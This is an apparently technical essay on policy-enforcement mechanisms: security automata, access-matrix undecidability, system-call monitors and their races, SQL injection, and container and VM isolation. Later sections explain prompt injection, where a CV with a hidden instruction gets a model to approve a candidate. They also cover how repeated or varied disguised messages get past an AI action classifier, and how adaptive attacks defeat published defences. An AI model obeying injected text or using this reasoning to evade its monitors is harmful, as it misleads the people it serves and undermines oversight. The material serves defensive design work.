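The pattern partly supports the equivalence view. One engineer may say that a WebAssembly program cannot reach the host's memory and another that the hardware blocks its out-of-bounds reads, yet both may be describing the same machine. In these systems, one can also easily confirm that missing paths depend on lower-level checks. Containers and virtual machines follow the same pattern on a larger scale.

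But some filters are not equivalent to a missing path. Version A's filter fails the first condition, and each forbidden message it doesn't recognise is an execution path for the assistant. Some missing paths also need no refusal underneath. LFI's special read instruction ignores the upper bits of the program's number, so there is no illegal address to refuse. *Action masking* and *constrained decoding* don't need a refusal either, because they remove forbidden options before a learning system chooses.

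Layers that rule out the same result can also differ in what they let a program attempt. A program under seccomp can issue a forbidden system call, and the kernel has to respond. LFI refuses to load a program that contains a system-call instruction, so the attempt never occurs. Someone who wants to know when a program misbehaves may prefer seccomp, for the same reason that developers prefer segment matching while they look for bugs.

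The first condition also matters because people can check a simple rule completely. LFI's early allowlists had errors, so programs may have been able to escape a sandbox that its developers believed to be closed, just as a mail filter can miss a message. But Sotoudeh and Yedidia could then go through all 2^32 possible instructions and test every one that the list allowed. Nobody can do the same for every message a mail assistant might write, because there are far too many and there is no exact rule for which ones reveal the inbox.

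## Which policies each approach can enforce

Keeping an extension inside its memory segment is an easy policy to check, because each write lands either inside the segment or outside it. Under other policies, whether an action is acceptable depends on what the program did earlier, what it does later, or what it would have done with different data. Researchers have proved that a mechanism that only watches a program run cannot enforce some of these policies. Structural prevention is also limited, because they have proved that no general procedure can tell whether a system's rules will ever let a program acquire a forbidden right.

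### Monitors that stop a program

Schneider analysed mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break the policy. These mechanisms include firewalls, kernels and memory-protection hardware, but not compilers or theorem-provers.

A monitor in this class has only the steps so far and the one the program is about to take. Let p(t) be true when the monitor accepts the trace t. Schneider shows that any policy such a monitor enforces must meet three conditions:

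1. A program complies exactly when p(t) is true for every trace t it can produce. The monitor judges each run alone because it sees no others.
2. If p(t) is false for a finite trace t, then p is false for every longer trace that begins with t. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor can't overlook a violation in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
3. If p(t) is false for an endless trace t, then p is already false for some finite beginning of t. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a point at which to intervene.

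Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, and monitors in the class can enforce only safety properties. They can't, for example, enforce a rule that nobody waits forever for a printer. However long someone has waited, the printer could still become free, so no finite trace breaks the rule.

Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*, diagrams of states and permitted steps. His automaton for "no send after a file read" has two states and starts in the one on the left:

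```
               FileRead
  [ no read ] ----------> [ read ]

  In "no read", any other step is allowed and the state stays the same.
  In "read", any step except Send is allowed and the state stays the same.
```

The "clean" and "alert" settings of the mail assistant's filter worked in the same way. Here is the automaton on two traces with the same three steps in different orders:

| | First trace | State afterwards | Second trace | State afterwards |
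|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 1** | Send | no read | FileRead | read |
| **Step 2** | FileRead | read | Compute | read |
| **Step 3** | Compute | read | Send | none, so the monitor stops the program |

Some safety properties need a memory that grows without limit instead of two states, but Schneider doubts that this matters for real security policies.

### Policies that depend on other runs

An *information-flow* policy restricts what people can work out about some data by observing the system. Suppose that the mail assistant shows a green or amber light on a public web page, and its owner doesn't want the light to reveal whether a lawyer has written to him. Here are three ways the assistant might behave:

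| Assistant | Light if there is no letter | Light if there is a letter | Does the light reveal the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | Green | Green | No |
| **Random** | Green or amber | Green or amber | No |
| **Revealing** | Green | Amber | Yes |

The revealing assistant has two possible runs, "no letter, green" and "letter, amber". The random assistant, which is harmless, can also produce both. A monitor that stops either run will therefore interfere with a harmless program, and a monitor that stops neither will let the revealing assistant reveal whether a letter came. The green light is informative only because the same assistant would have shown amber if a letter had come, and a monitor watching the green run cannot observe that other run.

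Stopping runs can even create a leak. If a monitor stopped the random assistant whenever it showed amber without a letter or green with one, only the revealing assistant's runs would remain. Safety properties don't have this problem, because a program that complies with one still complies after a monitor rules out some of its runs.

A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property. Schneider gives "no send after a file read" as a way to stop downloaded code from leaking information. The equivalent rule here would forbid the assistant from setting the light after reading the inbox. This would stop all three assistants, not just the revealing one.

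### Holding actions back, or only observing them

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own, as well as terminate the program. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken place, then release them all once the series complies with the policy. Databases handle transactions similarly.

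One of Schneider's examples shows what this adds. A customer pays for a service, and the seller's program should then provide it. Schneider's monitor can stop the program from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the program provide the service. An edit automaton can hold back the payment instead:

| The program attempts | The monitor lets out |
|---|---|
| pay | nothing yet |
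| serve | pay, then serve |

The policy that every customer who pays is served isn't a safety property, because the trace "pay" violates it but the longer trace "pay, serve" satisfies it.

Ligatti and colleagues call the policies that suit this technique *renewal properties*. An endless run complies with a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is also a renewal property. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any renewal property if a computer can check it on finite runs and a program that does nothing complies with it.

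A monitor that holds back actions still cannot enforce some ordinary requirements. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it opens files 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and so on. It eventually closes each file, but from the first step onwards at least one is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it has held back.

Edit automata also examine one run at a time, so they can't enforce information-flow policies exactly either. They can hold back an action only while the program doesn't need its result. For example, if a program needs the reply to an email before it can continue, a monitor can't hold the email back until it has checked what the program does with the reply.

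Nor can a monitor hold back actions that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. Schneider had noticed that this makes a limit on waiting time unenforceable, even though it is a safety property, and Basin and colleagues worked out exactly which policies are affected. They compare two policies with the same time limit:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request, unless it stops first.

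A monitor can enforce the rule about logins. It observes the failure, counts clock ticks and prevents logins until enough time has passed. It can't enforce the rule about deliveries, because it can't prevent clock ticks. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the system still complies, but the fourth tick breaks the rule. The monitor could refuse every request, but then it would also refuse those that the system was going to fulfil on time.

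Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. Every violation must happen at an action the monitor can prevent, an algorithm must be able to tell which finite traces could still belong to a compliant run, and the system must comply before it takes its first step. If a finite-state automaton describes the policy, an algorithm can work out in advance whether a monitor can enforce it, although this can take a lot of computation. No algorithm can do this for every policy that needs a *pushdown automaton*, which has an unlimited stack for its memory.

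### Checking or rewriting the program first

Structural methods often work on a program before it runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared monitoring with two such methods. *Static analysis* examines a program and, within a finite time, either accepts it unchanged or refuses to run it. *Program rewriting* changes the program first. If R(M) is the rewritten version of program M, a policy is enforceable by rewriting when an algorithm can produce R(M) for every M such that

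- R(M) always complies with the policy, and
- if M already complied, R(M) is equivalent to M.

The comparison depends on what "equivalent" means. If it meant having identical text, rewriting could never change a compliant program and would be no more powerful than static analysis. Hamlen and colleagues therefore consider looser definitions based on behaviour, such as producing the same output for every input. Four policies show how the methods then compare:

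| Policy | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program finishes on at least one input | No | No | No |

A static analysis can determine what a program will do in its first 100 steps by trying every possible input of 100 symbols, since the program can't read more than that in 100 steps. But no algorithm can always predict whether a program will ever write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can answer in every case. A monitor can prevent the write without predicting it, by stopping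 the program when it is about to write there.

This is a proven advantage of acting at run time. Hamlen and colleagues also show that a monitor can enforce every policy that static analysis can, by running the same analysis when the program loads. But their monitors can read the program's text, which Schneider's original definition did not allow. Static analysis, however, doesn't slow the program down, and it finds a problem before the program has done anything that someone might have to undo.

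Rewriting a program can enforce some policies that monitoring it cannot. Suppose a program can list the contents of a directory that holds a secret file, and the policy is that the program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. To detect a violation, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, which no algorithm can do for every program. Running two copies side by side wouldn't solve the problem, because one copy might take an unlimited time to catch up with the other. A rewriter can enforce the policy without detecting violations, by changing the program so that every directory listing leaves out the secret file. This makes no difference to a program that would have ignored the file anyway.

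A kernel could also achieve this result at run time by deleting the file's name from every listing it returns. Such a kernel would be a filter, because it changes the result of an attempted action. Unlike the monitors in the table, it doesn't need to work out which programs would misuse the name, because it hides the name from all of them. The secret file example therefore distinguishes mechanisms that must detect a violation from those that needn't, and a filter can be of either kind.

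### The correction to Schneider's result

Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties, and noted that they cannot enforce all of them. Viswanathan then added the requirement that an algorithm must be able to check finite traces. Hamlen, Schneider and colleagues showed that the resulting class still includes policies that monitors cannot enforce, although researchers had taken it to be exactly the class that monitors can enforce.

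A monitor can't enforce a policy that its own response would violate. For example, a monitor that can only terminate the program can't enforce a policy that forbids the program to terminate.

A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a service lends out a resource and has no way to take it back. A program announces "release" when it has finished, and the service may then lend the resource to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after releasing it. The monitor can recognise a violation when a program attempts a late "use", but it can't prevent that use, and another program may already have the resource. To prevent the conflict, the monitor would have to block "release" whenever the program might use the resource again, and no algorithm can predict that for every program.

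Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a monitor can actually enforce a policy only if the policy belongs to the original class and can also be enforced by rewriting. The rewriting conditions require the program and the monitor's interventions, taken together, to comply with the policy. Engineers can also redesign the service. If it lent out access through one of Miller's forwarders, it could end the program's access at "release" and so prevent late use.

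### Proving that a right cannot spread

Structural prevention depends on knowing that no execution path leads to the forbidden action. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could establish this for systems based on an access matrix. Their model adds a list of commands to the matrix. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, performs a fixed series of operations, such as adding a right, deleting one, or creating a new subject or resource. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before. (Harrison and colleagues call a system without such leaks "safe", which has nothing to do with safety properties.)

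For some systems, it is easy to tell whether a right can leak. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* gives an example in which one user owns one file and nobody has the right to read anything. Only one of the system's six commands adds a "read" right, and it works only for someone who already has that right, so no sequence of commands can give it to anyone. The "own" right does leak, because anyone who creates a file becomes its owner.

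Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether a right can leak. The commands can make the matrix simulate any computer program, with a right that leaks exactly when the program finishes, so an algorithm that could always detect leaks would solve the halting problem. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question remains undecidable for *monotonic* systems, in which nobody can remove rights, subjects or resources.

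The mail assistant's owner may need to know only whether "send" can ever appear in the assistant's empty cell for the mail-sending service. Tripunitara and Li prove that no algorithm can always answer this narrower question either. They also find two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main theorem still holds.

The theorem rules out a universal algorithm, but it still allows proofs about particular systems. Harrison and colleagues compare it with a result about grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can write a grammar for a programming language and prove it unambiguous. They also give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. Such systems are unrealistic because a single command can't both create a file and make someone its owner.

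Designers can also choose rules that are easier to analyse. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* reports that in 1976 Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Their approach, which became known as the *take-grant* model, represents rights as arrows between subjects and resources. A subject with a "take" right over another can copy the other's rights, and a subject with a "grant" right over another can pass its own rights to it. Because these rules are fixed, one can work out whether a right can spread by searching the graph for suitable connections, much as Miller looks for separate pieces in the argument about confinement.

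The undecidability result therefore shows a risk of flexible rules more than a weakness of structural prevention. Filters that consult the same matrix share that risk. If some sequence of commands adds "send" to the assistant's cell, a reference monitor will allow the assistant to send mail from then on. A filter that refuses all mail avoids the problem, provided that nobody can change its rule.

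### Forbidding more than the policy does

The limits on monitors apply to enforcement that is both sound and transparent, but structural designs often give up transparency by blocking harmless actions too. Version B of the mail assistant has no way to send mail, so it can't reveal anything about the inbox by mail. This achieves the aim of an information-flow policy that no monitor could enforce exactly, but it also rules out harmless messages, such as a reminder that the office is closed on Monday.

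A filter can make the same trade by refusing every message from the assistant. Outsiders then learn no more from the assistant's mail than they would from version B. Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, and in the extreme case the stricter policy permits no runs at all. The theorem about information flow is therefore no reason to prefer a system that lacks the path to a filter that refuses everything.

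The theorems prove that the policies a mechanism can enforce depend on the information it has and the actions it can control. A mechanism that observes only one run can't enforce an information-flow policy exactly. An analysis that must finish before the program starts can't always predict whether the program will write to the boot sector, but a monitor can stop the write when the program attempts it. A monitor can't enforce a deadline if it can't prevent the clock from advancing. None of these results shows that every filter is weaker than every structural design, or the reverse.

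Examining a program before it runs can still reduce how much harmless behaviour engineers have to forbid. Hamlen and colleagues mention JFlow, which uses static analysis to give guarantees about information flow. A similar analysis could reject any program in which the contents of the inbox influence the colour of the public light. It would accept the constant and random assistants. A monitor that forbade any change to the light after an assistant read the inbox would stop both. But a simple analysis would also reject an assistant that checks for a letter and then shows green either way, even though its light reveals nothing.

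## Whether a filter sees and recognises every forbidden action

The enforcement theorems assume a monitor that observes every relevant action and applies its rule correctly. Filters in use can fail at either. Version A of the mail assistant might reveal the inbox through a calendar invitation, which a filter on outgoing mail never checks, or through a message that the filter checks and wrongly judges harmless. These failures need separate fixes, since judging messages more accurately would not stop the leak through the invitation.

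### Routes around a system-call monitor

A system-call monitor is a filter between a program and the kernel. The easiest way to build one is to put the checks in the library of functions that programs normally use to make system calls. Jain and Sekar (2000), in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, describe this as efficient but unsuitable for security, because a program can bypass the filter by making a forbidden call without using the library.

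Janus, a sandbox for Unix programs, intercepts the calls in the kernel instead. When a program tries to open a file, a module in the kernel puts the program to sleep and passes the details to a separate monitor program. The monitor consults a policy file and answers "allow" or "deny". The kernel then either carries out the program's original call or returns an error.

Intercepting every call still left many ways to fail. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, sorts the problems that he and his colleagues met while building Janus into five types:

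| Type of problem | What happens | Does the monitor examine the forbidden action? |
|---|---|---|
| **Indirect paths** | The program reaches a file or connection by a route the monitor doesn't cover | No |
| **Race conditions** | Something the request depends on changes after the monitor approves it | No, it examines a different action |
| **Copying the operating system's work** | The monitor's own picture of the system is wrong | Yes, but it misjudges the action |
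| **Incomplete rules** | Permitted calls combine to give forbidden access | Yes, but only one call at a time |
| **Side effects of refusal** | The program carries on in a less secure state after a refusal | Yes, and the refusal causes the harm |

Indirect paths are hard to rule out because Unix offers so many of them. For example, another program on the same machine can fetch or change something for the sandboxed program without applying the sandbox's restrictions. To meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, someone has to find every route to every protected resource.

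Janus provides an example of the third type. To determine what kind of network connection a program held, its monitor kept its own record based on earlier calls. The developers overlooked one call that could make the record wrong, so the monitor could approve a connection that the policy forbade. They knew Unix well and several other people had read the code, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. The developers then changed the monitor to get this information from the kernel, which had always held the correct information.

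Garfinkel describes three successive rules for handling symbolic links, which are file names that stand for other files. Each rule closed a gap in the one before but left another open. He doubts that any choice of which system calls to permit could solve the problem in general.

Refusing a call can do harm when a program starts with administrator rights and then asks the kernel to remove them. If the monitor refuses that request and the program doesn't check the result, the program keeps running with all its rights. Garfinkel found this weakness in several common FreeBSD programs. He advises developers to allow such calls or stop the program. Structural prevention has the same drawback, because a program can also ignore the error it gets when the call is unavailable.

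### The gap between check and use

In Janus, the monitor makes a decision and the kernel acts on it a moment later. In between, other programs can change things that many requests depend on, such as what a file name refers to. If that happens, the kernel performs an action that the monitor never approved. This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check, and the same concern applies here even though the check is only microseconds old.

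Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, demonstrated the error in three monitoring systems. As a result of it, programs gained extra privileges and actions escaped the audit log. In his summary of the work, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2007), Watson attributes the error to the assumption that a system call happens in one indivisible step, which is false even on a computer with a single processor. He concludes that monitors wrapped around system calls are a bad idea on ordinary operating systems, and recommends building security checks into the kernel.

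Developers of monitors had already tried partial repairs. The second version of Janus, J2, copies file names and network addresses into protected kernel memory before the monitor reads them, so that no other program can alter them. The code for this copying makes up about a quarter of J2's kernel module. Copying a name doesn't help if the name comes to refer to a different file. J2 also does not allow multithreaded programs, in which several strands of execution share memory and settings, because its developers saw no simple way to make them safe.

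Seccomp avoids the gap between check and use because its rules can't follow a pointer to read a file name. The Linux documentation page *seccomp filter* describes this limit as a protection against time-of-check errors, since the kernel uses the same values that the rule checks.

Newer versions of Linux also let a seccomp rule hand a call to a supervising program, which can look up the file name. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, developers should not base security decisions on this, because they would be "inherently race-prone". But the supervisor can perform the operation itself and return the result to the calling program. Researchers are still studying the pitfalls of intercepting system calls and ways to avoid them, for example in *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025).

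### Ostia

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, had built a whole sandbox on the idea that a trusted program should perform the operation. They compared it with J2, which they had also helped to develop:

```
J2:     program asks -> monitor checks -> kernel carries out the program's call
Ostia:  program asks -> helper checks and opens the file -> program gets the open file
```

Ostia's kernel module refuses every call that would give a program direct access to a file or a network connection. To open a file, a sandboxed process sends a message to its own trusted helper, which checks the request against the policy, opens the file and passes back a file descriptor. The process then reads and writes through the descriptor without further checks, as a program in Capsicum's capability mode does.

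This removes most of the races. The helper checks and uses its own copy of the request, which the sandboxed program can't access, and it keeps its own record of settings such as the current folder. Other programs still share the file system, so a helper that opened files carelessly would bring races back. But developers can write the helper to open files safely, whereas J2 can only allow or refuse the call the program made.

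| | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| **Code in the kernel** | 1,400 lines | 200 lines |
| **Trusted code outside the kernel** | 3,000 lines | 3,200 lines |
| **Multithreaded programs** | Refuses them | Runs them |
| **Extra time for web serving, decompression and audio encoding** | 0.2% or less | 0.5% or less |
| **Extra time for building a program from source** | 8.1% | 24.5% |

The saving in kernel code matters most, because an error in the kernel could expose the whole machine, while an error in the helper would usually defeat only the sandbox. Garfinkel and colleagues spent a few days writing Ostia's module and many weeks on J2's. Ostia needs another 1,000 lines to turn system calls into messages, but they run inside the sandboxed program, and the sandbox's security doesn't depend on them. Building a program is close to a worst case for speed because it involves so many restricted calls.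 Opening one file took 31 microseconds under Ostia, 20 under J2 and 4 with no sandbox.

Ostia was faster than J2 when many processes ran at once. When 100 processes shared the work of opening and closing a million files, Ostia took 32 seconds and J2 took 376. The difference comes from J2's use of one monitor for all the processes, which was a separate design choice. The original Janus gave each process its own monitor.

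The helper is still a filter, but the sandboxed program can no longer open a file without it, so the file the program gets is always the one the helper approved. The approval can still be wrong. If the policy lists the wrong folder, Ostia will open the files in it, just as J2 would let the program open them.

### A query with an apostrophe

Filters also make mistakes about actions that do pass through them. Software for databases offers a well-known way to reduce what a filter has to recognise. Programs often send a database instructions in a language called SQL, where quotation marks show the beginning and end of a piece of text. Suppose the mail assistant wants the address of somebody called O'Hara. Its developers could write the query in three ways:

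```
Pasted in:      SELECT email FROM contacts WHERE name = 'O'Hara'
Escaped:        SELECT email FROM contacts WHERE name = 'O''Hara'
Parameterised:  SELECT email FROM contacts WHERE name = ?
                value for ?  :  O'Hara
```

In the first version, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name. The rest of the name falls outside the quotation marks, so the database tries to read it as an instruction and reports an error. O'Hara triggered this by accident, but when someone does it deliberately, it is called *SQL injection*, and it can let an outsider read or change the whole database.

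*Escaping* marks the apostrophe as an ordinary character, in this case by doubling it. It is a filter that changes its input, and it can fail in the same two ways as a mail filter. The escaping code can miss a character that has a special meaning, or developers can fail to apply the code to some text from outside.

In the third version, the database receives the instruction with a placeholder in it and receives the name separately. The instruction is complete without the name, so nothing in the name can alter it. The database treats O'Hara and a malicious piece of text in the same way, so no component has to tell them apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the database can never interpret a parameter (here, the name) as an instruction, whatever the input.

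Perfect escaping would produce the same results as parameters, as the equivalence view predicts. Some database libraries even implement parameters by escaping the values. The advantage of parameters is that the database software's developers deal with special characters once, so each application's developers don't have to. Application developers can still paste text into a query elsewhere in the program. Parameters also don't restrict who can get O'Hara's address, so the system still needs a permission check.

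### Instructions and data in a language model

David C argues that language models have no equivalent of a database's parameterised query. A model receives the developer's instructions and any outside text as one sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. This attack is called *prompt injection*, and any email the mail assistant reads could contain one.

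Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or try to detect injected instructions. David C replies that all of these impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't make one internally. He is especially wary of denylists of suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it lacks that internal distinction. Tymshare could repair its compiler by letting it choose which authority to use, but a model that has mistaken a stranger's instruction for its owner's would choose the wrong one.

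The argument is about current models, and its conclusion is only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Training might still make successful injections rare. But if training worked 99 times in 100, the model would still fail once in 100, whereas the safety of a correctly parameterised query doesn't depend on the database recognising attacks.

David C recommends using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, so that protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He also likes the rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more rights than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that reads mail from strangers couldn't write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

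The history of SQL injection suggests that a remedy does little good until developers use it. The attacks have been known since the 1990s, but according to David C they peaked around 2010 because few database-backed websites were protected. They became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers add language models to most applications without designing against prompt injection.

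### Repeated attempts at a classifier

When there is no exact rule for what to forbid, developers often use a *classifier*, a program that has learned from examples to sort inputs into categories such as "harmless" and "forbidden". Every classifier makes some mistakes, so the earlier calculation for version A's filter applies here too. For a miss rate m and n independent attempts, the probability that at least one forbidden message gets through is

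1 − (1 − m)^n

| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| **0.1%** | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| **0.01%** | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

While the risk is small, making the classifier ten times more accurate only means that an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is easy if a program makes them. If one leaked message is enough to do the damage, the average miss rate is a poor measure of how safe the inbox is.

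Attempts are seldom independent, however. If a faulty assistant sends the same forbidden message 500 times, a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block all 500 or none, so the risk stays at 1%. An attacker who varies the message can have a higher chance of success than the table shows. Suppose there are 100 ways to disguise a message and the classifier misses exactly one. Someone who tries each disguise once, in random order, has a 50% chance of success within 50 attempts, compared with 39% for independent attempts. They are certain to find the disguise that works by the hundredth attempt, and can then use it successfully every time.

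Attackers can also learn from refusals, and they choose messages that the classifier's developers may never have tested. Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested published defences and found that attackers who adapted to each one could get past most of them. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write that cleaning up inputs and separating outside text from instructions help but "are not yet reliable".

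A filter's published accuracy may not show how often it misses forbidden actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter that checks each action an AI agent proposes and allows it, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it for review. It relies mainly on 170 written rules, with a language model as an optional judge for unclear cases. The filter gave the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test cases, but the 15 errors could be dangerous actions it allowed or harmless ones it blocked. It scored 96.7% on another 630 cases, but Yang had patched the rules by then and doesn't present the result as a test on unseen cases. It scored about 93% on commands whose text had been disguised.

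Most failed attempts reveal that somebody is trying, so the owner can stop the attacker early. Suppose the classifier has a 1% miss rate and the owner shuts the assistant down after its third refused message. The attacker then succeeds only if a message gets through before the third refusal, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. With 100 attempts and no shutdown, the probability would be 63%.

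A lockout is only practical if the classifier rarely refuses harmless messages. If it wrongly refuses 1% of them and the assistant sends 200 a day, two harmless messages a day will count towards the limit of three, and the assistant will shut down every day or two. The owner could raise the limit, but that gives an attacker more attempts. A lockout also does little to limit an attacker's attempts if the count of refusals resets whenever the attacker uses a new email address or the assistant restarts.

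### What filters do better

Developers can change a filter without rebuilding the program it restricts. If someone finds a new way to disguise a forbidden action, whoever maintains version A's filter may be able to add a rule for it the same day. Google's move to memory-safe languages, by contrast, took years to reduce the number of errors in Android. But anyone with permission to edit a filter's rules can also weaken them just as quickly.

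A filter can also record what it refuses. David C expects most attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a series of failed calls can reveal the attack before it succeeds. Version B of the mail assistant gives less warning, because it has no send function to call and its owner may never learn that an email told it to send something. But a filter's log shows only the forbidden actions that the filter recognised. The filter records a missed message as harmless, and Watson's results show that a gap between check and use can keep an action out of the log altogether.

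Filters can also judge content, which restrictions on resources can't. A mail assistant that answers strangers depends on this kind of check. Yang gives the example of an AI agent that leaks a customer database over a connection it is allowed to use, without leaving its sandbox. AgentTrust keeps a history of each session to catch dangerous sequences whose individual steps look harmless, much as Schneider's automaton records that a program has read a file. If its language-model judge is unavailable, AgentTrust sends unclear cases for review instead of allowing them. Yang presents AgentTrust as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

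## Whether isolation holds

A mail assistant behind an imperfect filter may eventually succeed at a forbidden action if it keeps trying, but an isolated one never will as long as the isolation holds. Much of the case for structural prevention depends on that condition. Engineers can isolate a program with anything from an ordinary process to a machine with no network connection, but the program still shares something with the outside world in every case.

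### From a process to an unplugged machine

| Where the program runs | What it still shares | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate process** | Kernel, files, network, hardware | The kernel's memory protection and permission checks |
| **Container** | Kernel, hardware | The kernel and the container's settings |
| **User-space kernel (gVisor)** | Hardware, and the host's kernel indirectly | gVisor and the parts of the host's kernel it uses |
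| **Small virtual machine (Firecracker)** | Hardware, and the host's kernel indirectly | Firecracker, the processor's support for virtual machines, and the host's kernel |
| **Separate machine** | The network, and perhaps storage | The network's rules and every service the machine can reach |
| **Machine with no network** | The room, and anything people carry in or out | The people with access to it |

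A separate process has its own memory but uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Restrictions such as seccomp limit the requests the process can make to the kernel, and they add little overhead. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that confines AI agents' code in this way and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. But the developers of gVisor, a sandbox from Google, point out that a single large kernel still enforces all the restrictions, and the restricted program can still make calls to it.

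A *container* is a group of processes that the kernel gives a private view of files, other processes and the network. Containers that share a kernel also share its bugs, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) gives the example of Amazon, which put each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine, and Microsoft's Azure, which ran different customers' containers on one kernel. A kernel bug could therefore expose one customer to another on Azure but not on Amazon.

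Docker, the best-known container software, blocks only 44 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls by default. Blocking many more would break ordinary programs. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020), in *Firecracker*, cite a finding that a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224 of them. Containers add little delay. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, timed a simple system call at 0.29 microseconds in a Docker container and 0.22 outside one.

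gVisor adds a *user-space kernel*, a program that does a kernel's job without a kernel's privileges. This program, called the Sentry, receives the container's system calls and carries them out itself. Anjali and colleagues found that it supported 237 calls and needed only 53 of the host's calls to do so. The Sentry never passes a call straight to the host, so gVisor avoids the gap between check and use that defeated older system-call monitors. To open a file on the host, it asks a separate helper, which returns a file descriptor much as Ostia's helper does.

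These extra steps were slow in 2019. Young and colleagues found that opening and closing a file through the helper took 518 microseconds, 216 times as long as in a Docker container. With a file that the Sentry kept in its own memory, it took 12 times as long. gVisor's *Performance Guide* distinguishes slowdowns caused by having another layer, which are permanent, from those caused by immature code, which developers can reduce.

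The delay from gVisor is more noticeable in some kinds of work than in others. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment of AI agents in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads take 20% to 40% longer. This overhead hardly mattered because the agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each language model response.

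A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. Amazon built Firecracker to run small virtual machines for its cloud services. Its designers assume that the program inside a virtual machine may take over the guest kernel. To reach the host, the program would then have to get past the processor's virtualization features, Linux's 120,000 lines of code for virtual machines, and Firecracker's 50,000. QEMU, the more widely used alternative to Firecracker, has over 1.4 million lines.

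Firecracker is small partly because its designers left out features such as USB, sound and video devices. A bug in the code for such a device therefore can't help anyone escape from a virtual machine. The designers also put a filter around Firecracker itself, in case a program breaks into it from inside a virtual machine. According to Agache and colleagues, the filter allows 24 system calls, although Anjali and colleagues counted 36 in the version they tested.

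A Firecracker virtual machine boots in under 125 milliseconds and adds about 3 megabytes of memory overhead. In the 2020 tests, the overhead was greater for input and output. Network traffic reached about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host, and the disk completed about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of over 340,000. The developers expected to improve both. The makers of Tracekit Box, which runs each AI agent's job in its own virtual machine, chose Firecracker because they considered it the strongest isolation that starts quickly enough.

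The next table combines counts from Anjali and colleagues with start-up times from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing system. The times are much longer than Firecracker's 125 milliseconds because they include starting a complete container as well as booting the virtual machine.

| | Ordinary process | Docker container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host system calls allowed** | All, about 350 | All but 44 | 53 | 36 |
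| **Lines of host kernel code run in tests** | 63,163 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |
| **Time to start a container** | Does not apply | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 2.4 s |

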